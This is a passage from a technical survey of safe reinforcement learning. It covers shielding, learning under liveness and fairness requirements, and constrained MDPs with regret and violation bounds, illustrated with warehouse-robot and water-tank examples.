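This method needs a model of the whole game and does not work with neural networks that estimate values instead of storing one for each state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) avoided both problems by moving the safety rules into a separate shield, which needs to model only what matters for safety.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy, but it doesn't know how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The construction has four steps:

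1. Translate the requirement into a safety automaton, which reads the actions and observations and enters an error state when they break the requirement. For the tank, it remembers how long ago the valve moved.
2. Write a second automaton, the *abstraction*, that describes what the environment might do. It tracks the water level to the nearest litre and accepts any change that the flow limits permit. It must accept everything the real tank can do, and it may accept more. It contains no probabilities and no energy costs.
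3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment chooses each observation and the agent chooses each action. The agent loses if it breaks the requirement while the observations still fit the abstraction. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. Find the set W of states from which the agent can avoid losing whatever the environment does, by pruning as before. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in W.

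The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres may flow in and none may flow out. A rule based only on the next second would let the agent open the valve at 95 litres, and the agent could no longer prevent an overflow.

The designer can put the shield before or after the agent's choice. In *pre-shielding*, the agent receives a list of permitted actions and picks one. In *post-shielding*, the agent picks any action and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out that several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes pre-shielding easy. Post-shielding works with any agent, including one that has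 finished training.

With post-shielding, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn when the shield replaces its action. If the agent credits the resulting reward to the action it proposed, it may keep proposing unsafe actions forever, since it is never penalized for them. If it records a penalty for the proposed action instead, it will tend to avoid unsafe actions, but this is not guaranteed. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

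### Why learning still converges

To the learner, the environment and the shield together form another MDP. Each state combines an environment state and a shield state, and proposing a blocked action has the same effect as proposing its replacement. Any algorithm that converges to an optimal policy on every finite MDP therefore does so on this one.

The argument requires that the learner can see the shield's state, such as how long the valve has been open, unless the environment's state already determines it. It also requires that the shield stay the same throughout, including the probabilities with which it chooses replacement actions.

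The safety proof requires neither condition and doesn't depend on the learner. It holds from the first step, even if the agent acts at random or its learning algorithm never converges. An engineer can change the rewards or replace the learning algorithm without proving safety again.

The learner converges to the best policy among those the shield permits. This is the constrained optimum only if the abstraction is exact in everything that affects safety. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible given the abstraction and everything observed so far. Whenever it blocks an action, there is some MDP consistent with both in which that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The real environment may be a different MDP in which the action is harmless.

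### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields on small tasks and one Atari game, with these results:

| Task | Requirement | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit coloured areas in order on a 9×9 grid | No crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | Violations, and a lower final reward if the penalty for them was large | No violations, faster learning |
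| The same on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | Violations | No violations, but only one of four settings found the best path |
| Drive a car around a block | Never hit a wall | Still crashing at the end of training | No crashes, faster learning |
| Seaquest, a submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without a rescued diver | Similar score | Similar score, no violations |
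| Heat the water tank cheaply | The tank and valve rules above | Optimal policy | Optimal policy, much sooner |

The shields for the grids, the car and the tank each took about two seconds or less to compute. On the larger grid, the successful agent ranked three actions at each step, the shield carried out the first safe one, and the agent received no penalty for the others. Agents that named only one action or received penalties settled on worse paths. The convergence proof does not rule out such differences, because it does not cover how good a policy is after limited training.

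These were favourable conditions for a shield. The grid abstractions were exact, and in Seaquest the shield had direct access to the simulator's depth and oxygen values, while the agent received only the screen image. The faster learning is also unsurprising when the hard part of the task is avoiding accidents. Könighofer and colleagues report a similar result for a simulated delivery drone that must avoid a hostile drone. The shielded agent had no collisions and learned in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. The unshielded agent eventually reached about the same reward, but only after many collisions.

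### An extra transition and a missing one

An abstraction can be wrong in two ways, with different results. As an example of the first, suppose the inspection point has a better desk, where packing earns 2 per step instead of 1. Walking there is safe, so the constrained optimum is 2 per step. But the owner has never tested the floor and cautiously adds a transition from walking to the stairwell. Every action in the corridor now appears to risk a fall, so pruning removes the corridor, and the robot may no longer leave its first desk. It learns to pack there forever for 1 per step. This policy is optimal among those the shield permits, but it earns half of the constrained optimum. More training cannot help, because the robot never walks down the corridor, so it never gathers evidence that walking is safe.

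Suppose the owner drew the map on a day when the stairwell door was shut, and left out the transition from hurrying to the stairwell. The shield then permits hurrying. If the robot skids through the door once in 1,000 tries, it has a 63% chance of falling within its first 1,000 hurried trips, and if it keeps hurrying it will fall with probability one. The proof is correct, but only for a building without that door. Until the first fall, the robot's record is perfect, so it gives the owner no sign that the map is missing a transition.

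The construction also removes protection after any observation that contradicts the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues count such an observation as a win for the agent, since they guarantee safety only in environments that fit the abstraction. The agent can't lose the game after a win, so the shield permits every action from then on, even if the contradiction was harmless. For example, if the robot once rolls back to its desk when, under the abstraction, it must reach the inspection point, the shield no longer protects it from the stairwell either. Könighofer and colleagues advise designers to provide a fallback for states in which the shield has no safe action to offer, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action. It would make sense to trigger the same fallback whenever an observation contradicts the model.

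Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, prove that a shield for a safety requirement stays sound even if its model includes transitions that the environment lacks. If the agent must also reach a goal, their proof needs the exact transition graph. Otherwise, the model's only route to the goal might depend on a transition that doesn't exist, and the shield would let the agent enter a state from which it can never reach the goal. They add that a hard guarantee is generally impossible with less than exact knowledge of the graph.

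In a simulator, a program can extract the model that a shield needs. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model from a grid world with a single command, so the user need not write or read it. A real warehouse has no source code from which to extract a model. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle models with billions of states, so size is less of an obstacle than it used to be, but they stress that every guarantee is relative to the model. For example, a shield can keep a drone out of any state marked "collision", but the drone may still hit a power line that its camera fails to recognise.

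### When the agent cannot see its state

The 2017 shields work only if the safety-relevant part of the current state is known. Carr and colleagues drop this assumption. Their program keeps a list of all the states the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations, and updates the list from the transition graph alone. The shield permits an action only if the agent could still meet the requirement from every list that might result. The safety guarantee remains absolute if the graph is correct. The guarantee about reward no longer holds, because no algorithm can compute an optimal policy for every partially observed MDP, even from a complete model.

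One study tested five learning algorithms on six grid tasks with hidden information. An agent using one of these algorithms, REINFORCE, never broke the requirement when it had a shield. Without the shield, it broke the requirement in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and 1,023 times after training.

They also tested whether the agent could learn to do without its shield. When they switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, there were 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards. Phasing it out gradually reduced these to 27 during training and 5 afterwards. That rate might be acceptable where an accident is only a nuisance, but the five remaining violations show that the agent had not fully learned what the shield enforced.

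A shield built from the graph can still do little to help the agent complete its task. In a pursuit task where the agent must reach an exit, an agent moving at random succeeded 8% of the time with a shield and about 1% without one. Carr and colleagues prove that a shielded agent will eventually reach its goal if it never permanently stops trying any permitted action, but they give no limit on how long this takes.

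### Continuous movement

Robots can turn by any angle and drive any distance, so their states and actions do not form a finite list. An engineer can divide them into cells, but the shield must then treat everything in a cell alike. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields directly from formulas about real numbers. Before deployment, a program checks that every possible situation has at least one action that meets all the rules. The shield can then find the closest safe action whenever the agent proposes an unsafe one.

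This check found a problem that testing had missed. One set of rules required the robot to avoid obstacles and not to repeat any recent action in the same place. The shield always found a permissible action in 500 test episodes, but the check showed that some situations had none.

Kim and colleagues removed the need for a finite list of states and actions, but they still assume that the designer knows the part of the robot's motion that matters for safety and that this part is deterministic. They do not prove that the agent will learn an optimal policy. In their main test, a robot had to reach a target using a laser scanner and no map. Without a shield, two fully trained agents crashed in about 3% of runs. With the shield, they did not crash in any run and succeeded about as often as they did without it.

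They also cut off one of these agents from the scanner. It crashed in 78% of runs and reached the target in 22%. The collision shield stopped the crashes but raised the success rate only to 40%. In the other runs, the robot mostly moved back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out. The rule against repetition and a search for the closest safe action raised the success rate to 69%.

This last version still crashed in about 1% of runs. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to the scanner, which measures distance in only a limited number of directions and so can miss an obstacle. In effect, the shield had the missing-transition problem again, even though it had passed a formal check. In a second test, where four simulated agents could see everything relevant, the shield eliminated all collisions, and success rose from 53–66% to at least 93%.

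### Learning the model as well

If nobody can supply the transition graph, the agent could try to learn it. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler et al. (2022) infer both the graph and the probabilities from experience and use them to build shields. A graph learned this way can lack any transition that has not yet occurred, so rare hazards are the most likely to be missing. Repeated updates also break the condition that the shield stays the same. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the first update, after 1,000 episodes, usually changes the shield so much that the agent effectively faces a new environment.

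*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) goes furthest in dropping the prior model. It replaces absolute safety with the weaker requirement that the probability of a violation stay below a limit ε. The agent learns two policies, one to earn reward and a backup to stay safe. At each step, the shield estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy. If the risk exceeds the limit for that step, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

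The probability of a violation is at most ε if the estimates are right, the limits for all steps add up to at most ε, and the backup policy is safe enough at the start. This is because the risk after the last step at which the reward-seeking policy acted is below that step's limit, and the risk before that step is at most the sum of the earlier limits.

This guarantee applies from the first step if the agent knows all the transition probabilities. If it has to estimate them, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the guarantee holds with high probability, but only after the agent has tried every action in every state about (H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ) times. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails because the estimates are too inaccurate, ε′ is smaller than the risk limit for a step, and H is a number of steps within which any excessive risk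 must become apparent. The agent has to know or guess H.

For the warehouse robot, with four places, four actions, H = 1, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is roughly 230,000 tries of each action in each place, ignoring a constant factor. If the robot skids once in 1,000 tries, it will fall down the stairs about 230 times before the guarantee begins. On an endless run, the limits must also shrink towards zero, so the number of tries needed grows without bound. RECREG's third mode, which estimates the risk directly without a model, has a guarantee only in the limit.

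Other methods avoid these falls by using prior knowledge. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build their shield from data collected beforehand, for example in a simulator, and plan for the worst probabilities that fit the data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) starts from a small region where the designer already has a shield, and accepts a new region only after that region passes a test. For the robot, the starting region could be the packing desk.

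RECREG converges to the best policy under its separate limits for each step, which may earn less reward than the best policy under the overall limit ε. A rival method, ProbShield, preserves the optimum under the overall limit but gives the agent a more complicated set of choices. When both methods were given the transition probabilities, RECREG earned more reward in all four test environments, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with bombs. Ease of learning evidently mattered more in these tests than the stronger optimality guarantee.

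Goodall and Belardinelli also applied RECREG to Seaquest, using a neural network that learns from experience to predict the game. RECREG scored higher than the methods they compared it with and had a low rate of violations. The 2017 shield, which read the oxygen level from the simulator, had no violations.

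## Learning under liveness and fairness requirements: the 2018 result

A shield can keep a robot out of the stairwell, but if inspections have no deadline, there is no moment when the shield must send the robot to inspect. A robot that has to keep inspecting needs a learning method that makes it inspect while it is still learning the rewards for its actions.

In *Probably Approximately Correct Learning in Stochastic Games with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016), Wen and Topcu proved that an agent facing both chance and an opponent can learn a memoryless policy that meets a recurrence requirement almost surely and comes within any chosen error of the best discounted reward. In 2018, Křetínský and colleagues published the central positive result for requirements beyond safety. It uses mean payoff instead of discounted reward and covers every omega-regular requirement, including requirements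 that must hold surely.

### The setting

The agent knows the transition graph and p_min but none of the transition probabilities. It learns the reward of a transition when that transition first occurs, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent has a single run without resets, and the requirement applies to the whole run. The payoff guarantee covers the mean payoff of that run, which is stronger than a guarantee about the average over many runs.

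The agent first uses the graph to prune every state from which no policy can meet the requirement. If the requirement has to hold almost surely, this takes polynomial time. If it has to hold surely, the agent must treat chance as an opponent, and the best known method takes slightly longer than polynomial time.

For a safety requirement, the agent could now disregard the requirement and learn as usual, but this doesn't work for "keep coming back to inspect". Packing must still be permitted, and an ordinary learner would soon find that packing earns the most and do nothing else.

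The counter that Bernet and colleagues used in 2002 would turn the requirement into a safety requirement, but it left the warehouse robot no time to pack. According to *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (2012), this kind of reduction permits the policies that keep the count of some bad event within a fixed bound. The bound does not depend on rewards, so an agent can lose its whole payoff under the reduction. Křetínský and colleagues therefore interleave learning with the required behaviour.

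### Exploring again and again

The paper's first figure contains two small MDPs. One can be retold as a warehouse robot choosing between two routes, A and B, from a hub. Route A takes the robot to the inspection point with probability x and otherwise to a packing desk. Route B takes it to an empty storeroom with probability y and otherwise to another packing desk. The robot then returns to the hub. A trip to a desk earns 1 on both steps, and any other trip earns nothing, so route A averages 1 − x per step and route B averages 1 − y. The owner wants the robot to keep inspecting.

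Suppose x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, and the robot knows neither value. Route A then averages 0.5 and route B averages 0.8. A robot that always takes A inspects infinitely often with probability one, but not surely, because it could miss the inspection point every time. A robot that always takes B never inspects.

The robot can try each route n times and compare the results. If B looks better, it takes B 29 times and then A once, and repeats this forever. Its mean payoff is (29 × 0.8 + 0.5)/30 = 0.79, and it inspects about once in 60 trips. If A looks better, it keeps taking A.

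The robot's estimates from these trials may be inaccurate. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate from n tries is off by η or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nη²). With about 88,000 tries of each route, both estimates are within 0.005 of the truth with probability at least 95%, and the robot then loses at most 0.01 per step if it chooses the wrong route. Otherwise, it may earn much less than it could, but it still inspects infinitely often with probability one, because it takes route A infinitely often whatever the estimates are.

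The general strategy works the same way in any *good* end component, meaning one in which the smallest number under the parity condition is even:

1. Choose actions at random for L steps and record what happens.
2. Compute the policy that would earn the most if the estimates were exact, ignoring the requirement.
3. Follow this policy for O steps, then choose |Q| actions at random, where |Q| is the number of states. Repeat this step forever.

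Each burst of random actions visits any given state with probability at least (p_min/|A|)^|Q|, where |A| is the number of actions. This bound may be very small, but it is the same for every burst, so with probability one the agent visits the smallest-numbered state infinitely often. In the original warehouse, which has three places after pruning, a burst of three random steps from the desk reaches the inspection point with probability 3/8. With O = 400, the robot loses at most five steps of packing per round of 403, so its mean payoff is at least 0.98.

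This strategy needs only finite memory, because the agent stops learning after the first step. If it keeps learning, with ever longer phases of exploration and exploitation, it achieves the exact optimum with probability one. Křetínský and colleagues choose the lengths so that during each later episode i, the running average stays within 2^(−i) of the optimum, except with probability at most 2^(−i). These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma only finitely many episodes fail. But each exploitation phase has to make up for all earlier losses. In their proof, when the optimum is close to 1, the exploitation phase of episode i is at least roughly 2^(2i+5) times as long as everything before it, which for i = 10 is a factor of about 33 million. The inspections that exploration provides therefore become rare even faster than in the schedules for a known environment.

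In a good component, the infinite-memory learning strategy does not depend on the requirement, which is most useful for fairness requirements. An agent that repeatedly explores at random will, with probability one, take every available action infinitely often in every state, so it treats every gate fairly, including gates its owner never considered. In a communicating MDP, a learner can therefore meet any number of fairness requirements almost surely and still reach the unconstrained optimum.

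### Giving up on reward

In the figure's other MDP, the robot can pack at a desk or send a parcel to a scanner, and each action earns a reward of r₀. If the scanner accepts the parcel, which happens with probability x, the robot earns r₁, puts the parcel on a shelf and returns to the desk for another r₀. If the scanner rejects the parcel, the robot earns nothing for that step and is back at the desk. The desk has number 2, the scanner 1 and the shelf 0, so the requirement is that if the robot uses the scanner infinitely often, the scanner must accept infinitely many parcels. This requirement has the same form as strong fairness.

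With r₀ = 0.2, r₁ = 1 and x = 0.5, a round with the scanner takes 2.5 steps on average and earns 0.8, or 0.32 per step, while packing earns 0.2 per step. The scanner is better whenever x·r₁ is greater than r₀, so the robot has to learn x.

Using the scanner forever meets the requirement almost surely, but not on every possible run, because the scanner could reject every parcel. If the owner wants the requirement to hold on every run, the robot can divide its use of the scanner into windows and switch to packing forever after any window without an accepted parcel. Then either every window contains an accepted parcel or the robot eventually packs forever, and it meets the requirement in both cases.

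The windows have to get longer, because if they all had the same length, the scanner would sooner or later reject every parcel in one of them with probability one, and the robot would end up packing. If p_min is 0.1, the robot knows that the scanner accepts each parcel with probability at least 0.1, so it can make window k long enough that the chance of no acceptance is at most 2^(−k). This takes 53 parcels for k = 8, 60 for k = 9 and 66 for k = 10. If the robot starts with k = 8, the chance that it ever gives up is at most 1/256 + 1/512 + … = 1/128, so it averages 0.32 with probability above 99%, and otherwise 0.2. Because the windows must keep growing, the sure version needs infinite memory, as in the repeated gamble that Almagor and colleagues described for a known environment.

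In a general good component, the agent runs the infinite-memory learning strategy and checks in each window whether it has visited the smallest-numbered state. If it has not, it falls back on a memoryless policy that surely meets the requirement. It can compute this policy from the graph before it starts. For any γ above 0, Křetínský and colleagues can choose the windows so that the agent achieves the exact optimum with probability at least 1 − γ.

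No policy can reduce γ to zero. If a policy might send another parcel after every possible series of rejections, then some possible run contains infinitely many rejections and no acceptances, which violates the scanner requirement. So under any policy that meets the requirement on every possible run, there is some finite series of rejections after which the robot packs forever, and this series has a positive probability.

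These proofs imply that p_min affects only the reward. If the true probabilities are smaller than p_min, the robot makes its windows too short and gives up too often, or stops exploring too early and picks a poor policy, but it still meets the requirement. An error in the graph, however, can make the robot violate the requirement, as it can with a shield.

### When learning has to stop

Suppose the warehouse has an east wing and a west wing, joined by a hall, and the owner wants the robot to eventually stop using the hall. The hall gets the number 1 and all other places get 2. The whole building is one end component, but its smallest number is odd, so it isn't good. Each wing is good on its own, which makes the building *weakly good*. The constrained optimum is the higher of the two wings' payoffs.

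The second figure in the paper by Křetínský and colleagues has this structure. The robot may cross the hall freely for a while, but then it must choose a wing and stay there. Under their strategy, the robot explores the whole building for a fixed time, picks the wing that looks better, moves at random until it gets there, and then follows one of the earlier strategies inside that wing. If the requirement has to hold surely, the robot also has a time limit for reaching the wing and a fallback in case it doesn't get there in time.

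The robot may choose the worse wing. If packing attempts succeed 60% of the time in one wing and 50% in the other, then after 100 attempts in each, the worse wing will look better about 7% of the time. Longer exploration makes this less likely but never impossible, so the robot cannot guarantee even a near-optimal payoff with probability one. It also cannot explore until it is certain which wing is better, because if the wings were equally good, it would keep crossing the hall forever and break the requirement.

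The robot can't be guaranteed to achieve the exact optimum, even with high probability. Whatever rule it uses to stop exploring, the wings could be so similar that it picks the worse one almost half the time. In that case it loses very little, so it can still be near-optimal with high probability. More memory doesn't help, because the robot can no longer learn anything about the wing it has left.

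The table shows the best payoff guarantee in each case, measured against the constrained optimum.

| The requirement holds | Memory | In a good component | In a component that is only weakly good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost surely | Finite | Near-optimum with probability one | Near-optimum with high probability |
| Almost surely | Infinite | Exact optimum with probability one | Near-optimum with high probability |
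| Surely | Infinite | Exact optimum with high probability | Near-optimum with high probability |

The first entry for a good component is stronger than in the 2018 paper, which gave near-optimality only with high probability. That paper mistakenly said that finite memory allowed nothing better, even without a requirement. *Finite-Memory Near-Optimal Learning for Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run Average Reward* (Kretínský, Michel and colleagues, 2020) corrected the mistake with a "forgetful" strategy. The agent explores, spends a long time following the policy that looks best, then discards everything it has learned and starts again.

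If 1% of rounds rest on bad estimates and each of these loses at most 1 per step, the long-run loss from them is at most 0.01 with probability one. An agent that learns only once has the same 1% chance of bad estimates, but it keeps them forever. The 2020 proof doesn't include a requirement, but it carries over to good components because the agent explores at random in every round and so meets the requirement almost surely. It doesn't carry over to the two wings, where starting again would mean crossing the hall again.

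The exact optimum remains impossible with finite memory. Suppose one action gives an average reward of 0.5 and another gives an unknown average reward p. If the agent's memory ever returns to an earlier state while it repeats the first action, with no chance of choosing the second in between, it will repeat the first action forever, which is the wrong choice if p = 0.75. If the agent always keeps some chance of choosing the second action, it will take that action a fixed share of the time, which lowers its average reward if p = 0.25.

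### Which component the agent ends up in

Most environments have transitions that cannot be undone, and so more than one end component. The general theorems of Křetínský and colleagues still guarantee that the agent meets the requirement, but the payoff guarantee is conditional on where the run ends up. Among the runs that end up in any given weakly good component, the payoff is within ε of the best that the requirement allows in that component, with probability at least 1 − γ. The theorems do not cover how the agent should choose a component.

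Suppose a lobby has one-way doors to two annexes, each with its own inspection point, and the robot can average 0.9 in one annex and 0.1 in the other. The theorem's guarantee still holds if the robot picks the wrong door and then averages 0.1.

Part of this loss is unavoidable, because the robot has no evidence about either annexe before it enters. Whichever door it prefers, the better annexe could be behind the other, so no learner can guarantee more than a 50% chance of choosing correctly. But the theorem would also permit the robot to leave a high-payoff region for no reason, as long as it does well wherever it ends up. Křetínský and colleagues mention that a designer can make the agent stay in a good component, or move on if the payoff there is disappointing. They leave open which rule is best and suggest treating the choice as a Canadian traveller problem, in which a driver has a map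 but discovers which roads are blocked only on reaching them.

The conditional guarantee also complicates the sure version. When the agent gives up in one component, its fallback policy may take it into another from which it can't return. Suppose 5% of runs give up in the first component, and no other runs reach the second. If the agent kept following its fallback policy there, every run that ended in the second component might have a poor payoff, and the guarantee for that component would fail. So the agent starts learning again in each new component it enters.

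In 2020, Kretínský and colleagues used simulations to show how much the choice of component can matter when an agent knows only part of the transition graph. The best policy in their five-state example has an average reward of 0.9. An agent that explored every region it might be able to return from eventually got stuck in a state with a reward of 0.1. A more cautious agent, which never risked leaving its initial component, approached an average of 0.3. Both agents met their optimality guarantees, so an agent can be "near-optimal" in this sense with only a ninth of the best possible average reward.

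### How much data the guarantee needs

The agent computes its policy from estimated probabilities, so the proof needs a bound on how much small errors in the estimates can reduce the payoff. If every estimate is within η of the truth and the estimated model has the same transition graph as the real one, the optimal payoffs of the two models differ by at most

4|Q|(η/p_min) / (1 − 2|Q|(η/p_min)),

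plus any error in the rewards. The division by p_min is there because the relative error is what counts. An error of 0.01 hardly matters for a probability of 0.5, but it could double a probability of 0.01. Křetínský and colleagues require

η ≤ ε·p_min / (24|Q|)

and allow a reward error of up to ε/4. Together these keep the difference between the two optimal payoffs below ε/2. Using one model's best policy in the other can at most double the loss, so the agent comes within ε of the optimum.

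With 10 states, p_min = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, every estimate has to be within η = 0.1 × 0.05/240, or about 0.00002, of the true probability. For a single probability, Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(40)/(2η²), or about 4.2 billion, samples at 95% confidence. If there are two actions and all the estimates have to be accurate at once, this rises to about 10 billion samples of each action in each state. The number of samples grows with the square of |Q|/(ε·p_min), so halving p_min quadruples it. The finite-memory strategy applies the bound with ε/4 instead of ε, which multiplies the number by 16.

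The agent also has to reach each state often enough to collect these samples, and it can't reset. The proof relies only on a probability of at least (0.05/2)^10, or about 10^(−16), that ten random steps reach a given state and try a given action there. Even without the factor of 16, the resulting bound on exploration is about 10^27 steps, or about 37 trillion years at a million steps per second. Mean payoff doesn't depend on any finite period, so this robot would be near-optimal under the theorem even though it acted at random throughout that time.

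Memory is less of a problem. In the formal construction, the agent stores a separate policy for every possible history of the learning phase. An ordinary program would need only counters, and a counter up to 10 billion takes 34 bits. In slides for a 2018 talk, Křetínský and colleagues listed efficient implementation and bounds on the number of samples among the open questions.

These are worst-case figures, and learning takes far less data in many environments. The robot choosing between routes A and B needed about 88,000 tries of each for an error ten times smaller. In a 2020 simulation by Kretínský and colleagues, an agent chose between an action averaging 0.5 and one averaging 0.75. It went through three cycles, each with 1,000 steps of exploration followed by 10,000 of exploitation. The agent identified the better action in all 50 runs, and its average reward, including exploration, was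 0.739.

With the same phase lengths, the agent did badly in an environment with a rare transition. One action gave a reward of 0.1 per step, while another had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a state that gave 1 per step. Most of the 150 runs never found that state while exploring and settled for 0.1, so the average reward was only 0.262. With exploration long enough for the true p_min, the agent could have brought its average reward as close to 1 as desired. In an unsuccessful run, the agent could not have learned from its data that the better state was reachable, so it needed prior knowledge of the graph and p_min to know that it should keep exploring.

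## Requirements stated as probabilities or budgets, from 2020

Most of the requirements so far have been absolute, such as that the robot must never fall or that it must keep inspecting with probability one. Many owners would accept a small risk for enough extra reward. Suppose the robot now delivers parcels, one per trip. A trip at walking pace earns 6 and never ends in the stairwell. A hurried trip earns 10 on average but ends there 2% of the time, and somebody then carries the robot back up for the next trip. The owner will accept a risk of at most 0.5% per trip.

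### Budgets and coin tosses

The standard model for this problem is the constrained MDP (CMDP), in which each action has a cost as well as a reward. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost within a budget b. A limit on the probability of a fall is a special case. If entering the stairwell has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost of a trip is the probability of falling, since the robot can fall only once per trip.

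A robot that always walks earns 6, and one that always hurries breaks the limit, so without randomness the robot cannot earn more than 6 within the limit. It does best by hurrying with probability 0.25 on each trip. Its risk is then 0.25 × 2% = 0.5%, and it earns 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 on average.

In an ordinary MDP a planner can work back from the last step and pick the best action in each state separately, so the agent never needs to randomise. This fails in a CMDP, because whether the agent can afford a risky action in one state depends on how much of the budget it spends in others. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, describe the usual alternative, a linear program over visit frequencies. Let q_h(s,a) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a. The program is

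maximise Σ q_h(s,a) · r_h(s,a)

subject to Σ q_h(s,a) · c_h(s,a) ≤ b,

where r is the reward and c the cost. The frequencies must also fit the transition probabilities, so the agent has to be in each state at step h exactly as often as it arrives there from step h − 1. From the solution, the planner reads off a policy that takes action a in state s with probability q_h(s,a) divided by the total for all actions in s. For the delivery robot, the program has only two unknowns, q(hurry) and q(walk), which add up to 1. The budget requires 0.02 · q(hurry) ≤ 0.005, so q(hurry) is 0.25.

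A shield that checks each action separately would rule out this policy. Hurrying has four times the permitted risk, so the shield would block it and the robot would earn 6. *ProSh* (2025) gives a similar example. The best policy within the budget takes each of two actions half the time, but an ordinary shield would block one of them.

### Learning within a budget

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities will lose some reward while it learns, and may exceed its budget. Over K episodes, such as trips, the *regret* is the total shortfall in reward from the constrained optimum, and the *violation* is the total excess over the budget. If both grow more slowly than K, their averages per episode tend to zero.

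Efroni and colleagues study an agent that initially knows none of the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. Before each episode, their OptCMDP algorithm considers all the models that fit the data so far and follows the policy that does best in the most favourable one. This optimism keeps the true optimum among the candidates with high probability, and leads the agent to try things it knows little about. Over K episodes, both regret and violation grow at most in proportion to √K, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many trips, the bound on excess falls is about 10 times as high.

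Many practical algorithms turn the budget into a penalty instead. They raise the penalty when the agent is over budget and lower it when the agent is under. This takes less computation, but Efroni and colleagues could bound only the *net* violation, in which episodes under budget cancel out episodes over budget. For example, a robot that hurries on every fourth trip and walks on the others exceeds the limit by 1.5 percentage points on one trip and stays 0.5 points below it on the next three. Its net violation is zero, even though it takes four times the permitted risk whenever it hurries.

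Two later papers give bounds without cancellation. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) gives bounds that grow as √K for both regret and violation, even when no policy can stay strictly below the budget. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) reduces the violation bound to almost a constant, but its regret bound grows as K^(5/6). For a million episodes, K^(5/6) is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for √K.

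To stay within the budget from the first episode, the agent needs a safe policy to follow before it has any data. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give it one whose expected cost is below the budget by a known margin. Their OptPess-LP algorithm follows this policy until it has enough data. It then considers only policies that stay within the budget under a pessimistic cost estimate, and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate. With high probability, no episode's policy exceeds the budget, and regret grows only as √K over K episodes.

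If the agent knows only that some policy has the margin d, Liu and colleagues bound the net violation by a constant that doesn't depend on K. For example, with ten-step trips, four places, four actions and d = 0.005, their formula gives about 10^12, even without its logarithmic and constant factors. The robot can't exceed its limit by more than one fall per trip, so this bound rules out nothing during the first trillion trips.

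A coin toss can also keep learning safe, as in S-OPS, an algorithm that Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse and improve. Before each episode, the agent chooses at random between its known safe policy and a policy it wants to try. If the safe policy costs at most β, the trial policy may cost as much as w, and the budget is b, it picks the safe policy with probability

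(w − b)/(w − β).

The expected cost of the episode is then within the budget even if the trial policy is as bad as feared. Suppose the delivery robot knows that walking is safe but knows nothing about hurrying. With w = 1, β = 0 and b = 0.005, it hurries on one trip in 200 and walks on the rest. Once it establishes that hurrying has a risk of at most 2%, it hurries on one trip in four, which is the constrained optimum.

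Learning this way is slow if the known policy is only just within the budget. Zuo and Stradi's MA-OPS algorithm first looks for a policy with a wider margin, while staying within the budget, and then uses that policy as its fallback. Its regret is of order √K/ρ + 1/(dρ), where ρ is the widest margin any policy can achieve, compared with √K/d for S-OPS. With K = 1,000,000, d = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 20,000 for MA-OPS and 1,000,000 for S-OPS, ignoring other factors. They prove that no algorithm that always stays within the budget can improve on MA-OPS's dependence on K, d and ρ by more than logarithmic factors.

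The table gives the leading terms for S states, A actions and H steps per episode, without logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | What the agent knows | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Only that some policy is within the budget | H²√(S³AK) | H²√(S³AK), without cancellation |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | That some policy has margin d | (H³/d)√(S³AK) | Constant, with cancellation |
| OptPess-LP | A policy with margin d | (H³/d)√(S³AK) | None |
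| S-OPS | A policy with margin d | (H²S/d)√(AK) | None |
| MA-OPS | A policy with margin d | √K/ρ + 1/(dρ), times factors in S, A and H | None |

"None" means that every policy the agent follows has an *expected* cost within the budget. A delivery robot that hurries a quarter of the time falls down the stairs about five times in every 1,000 trips, but still counts as having no violations in this sense.

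### The price of zero violation

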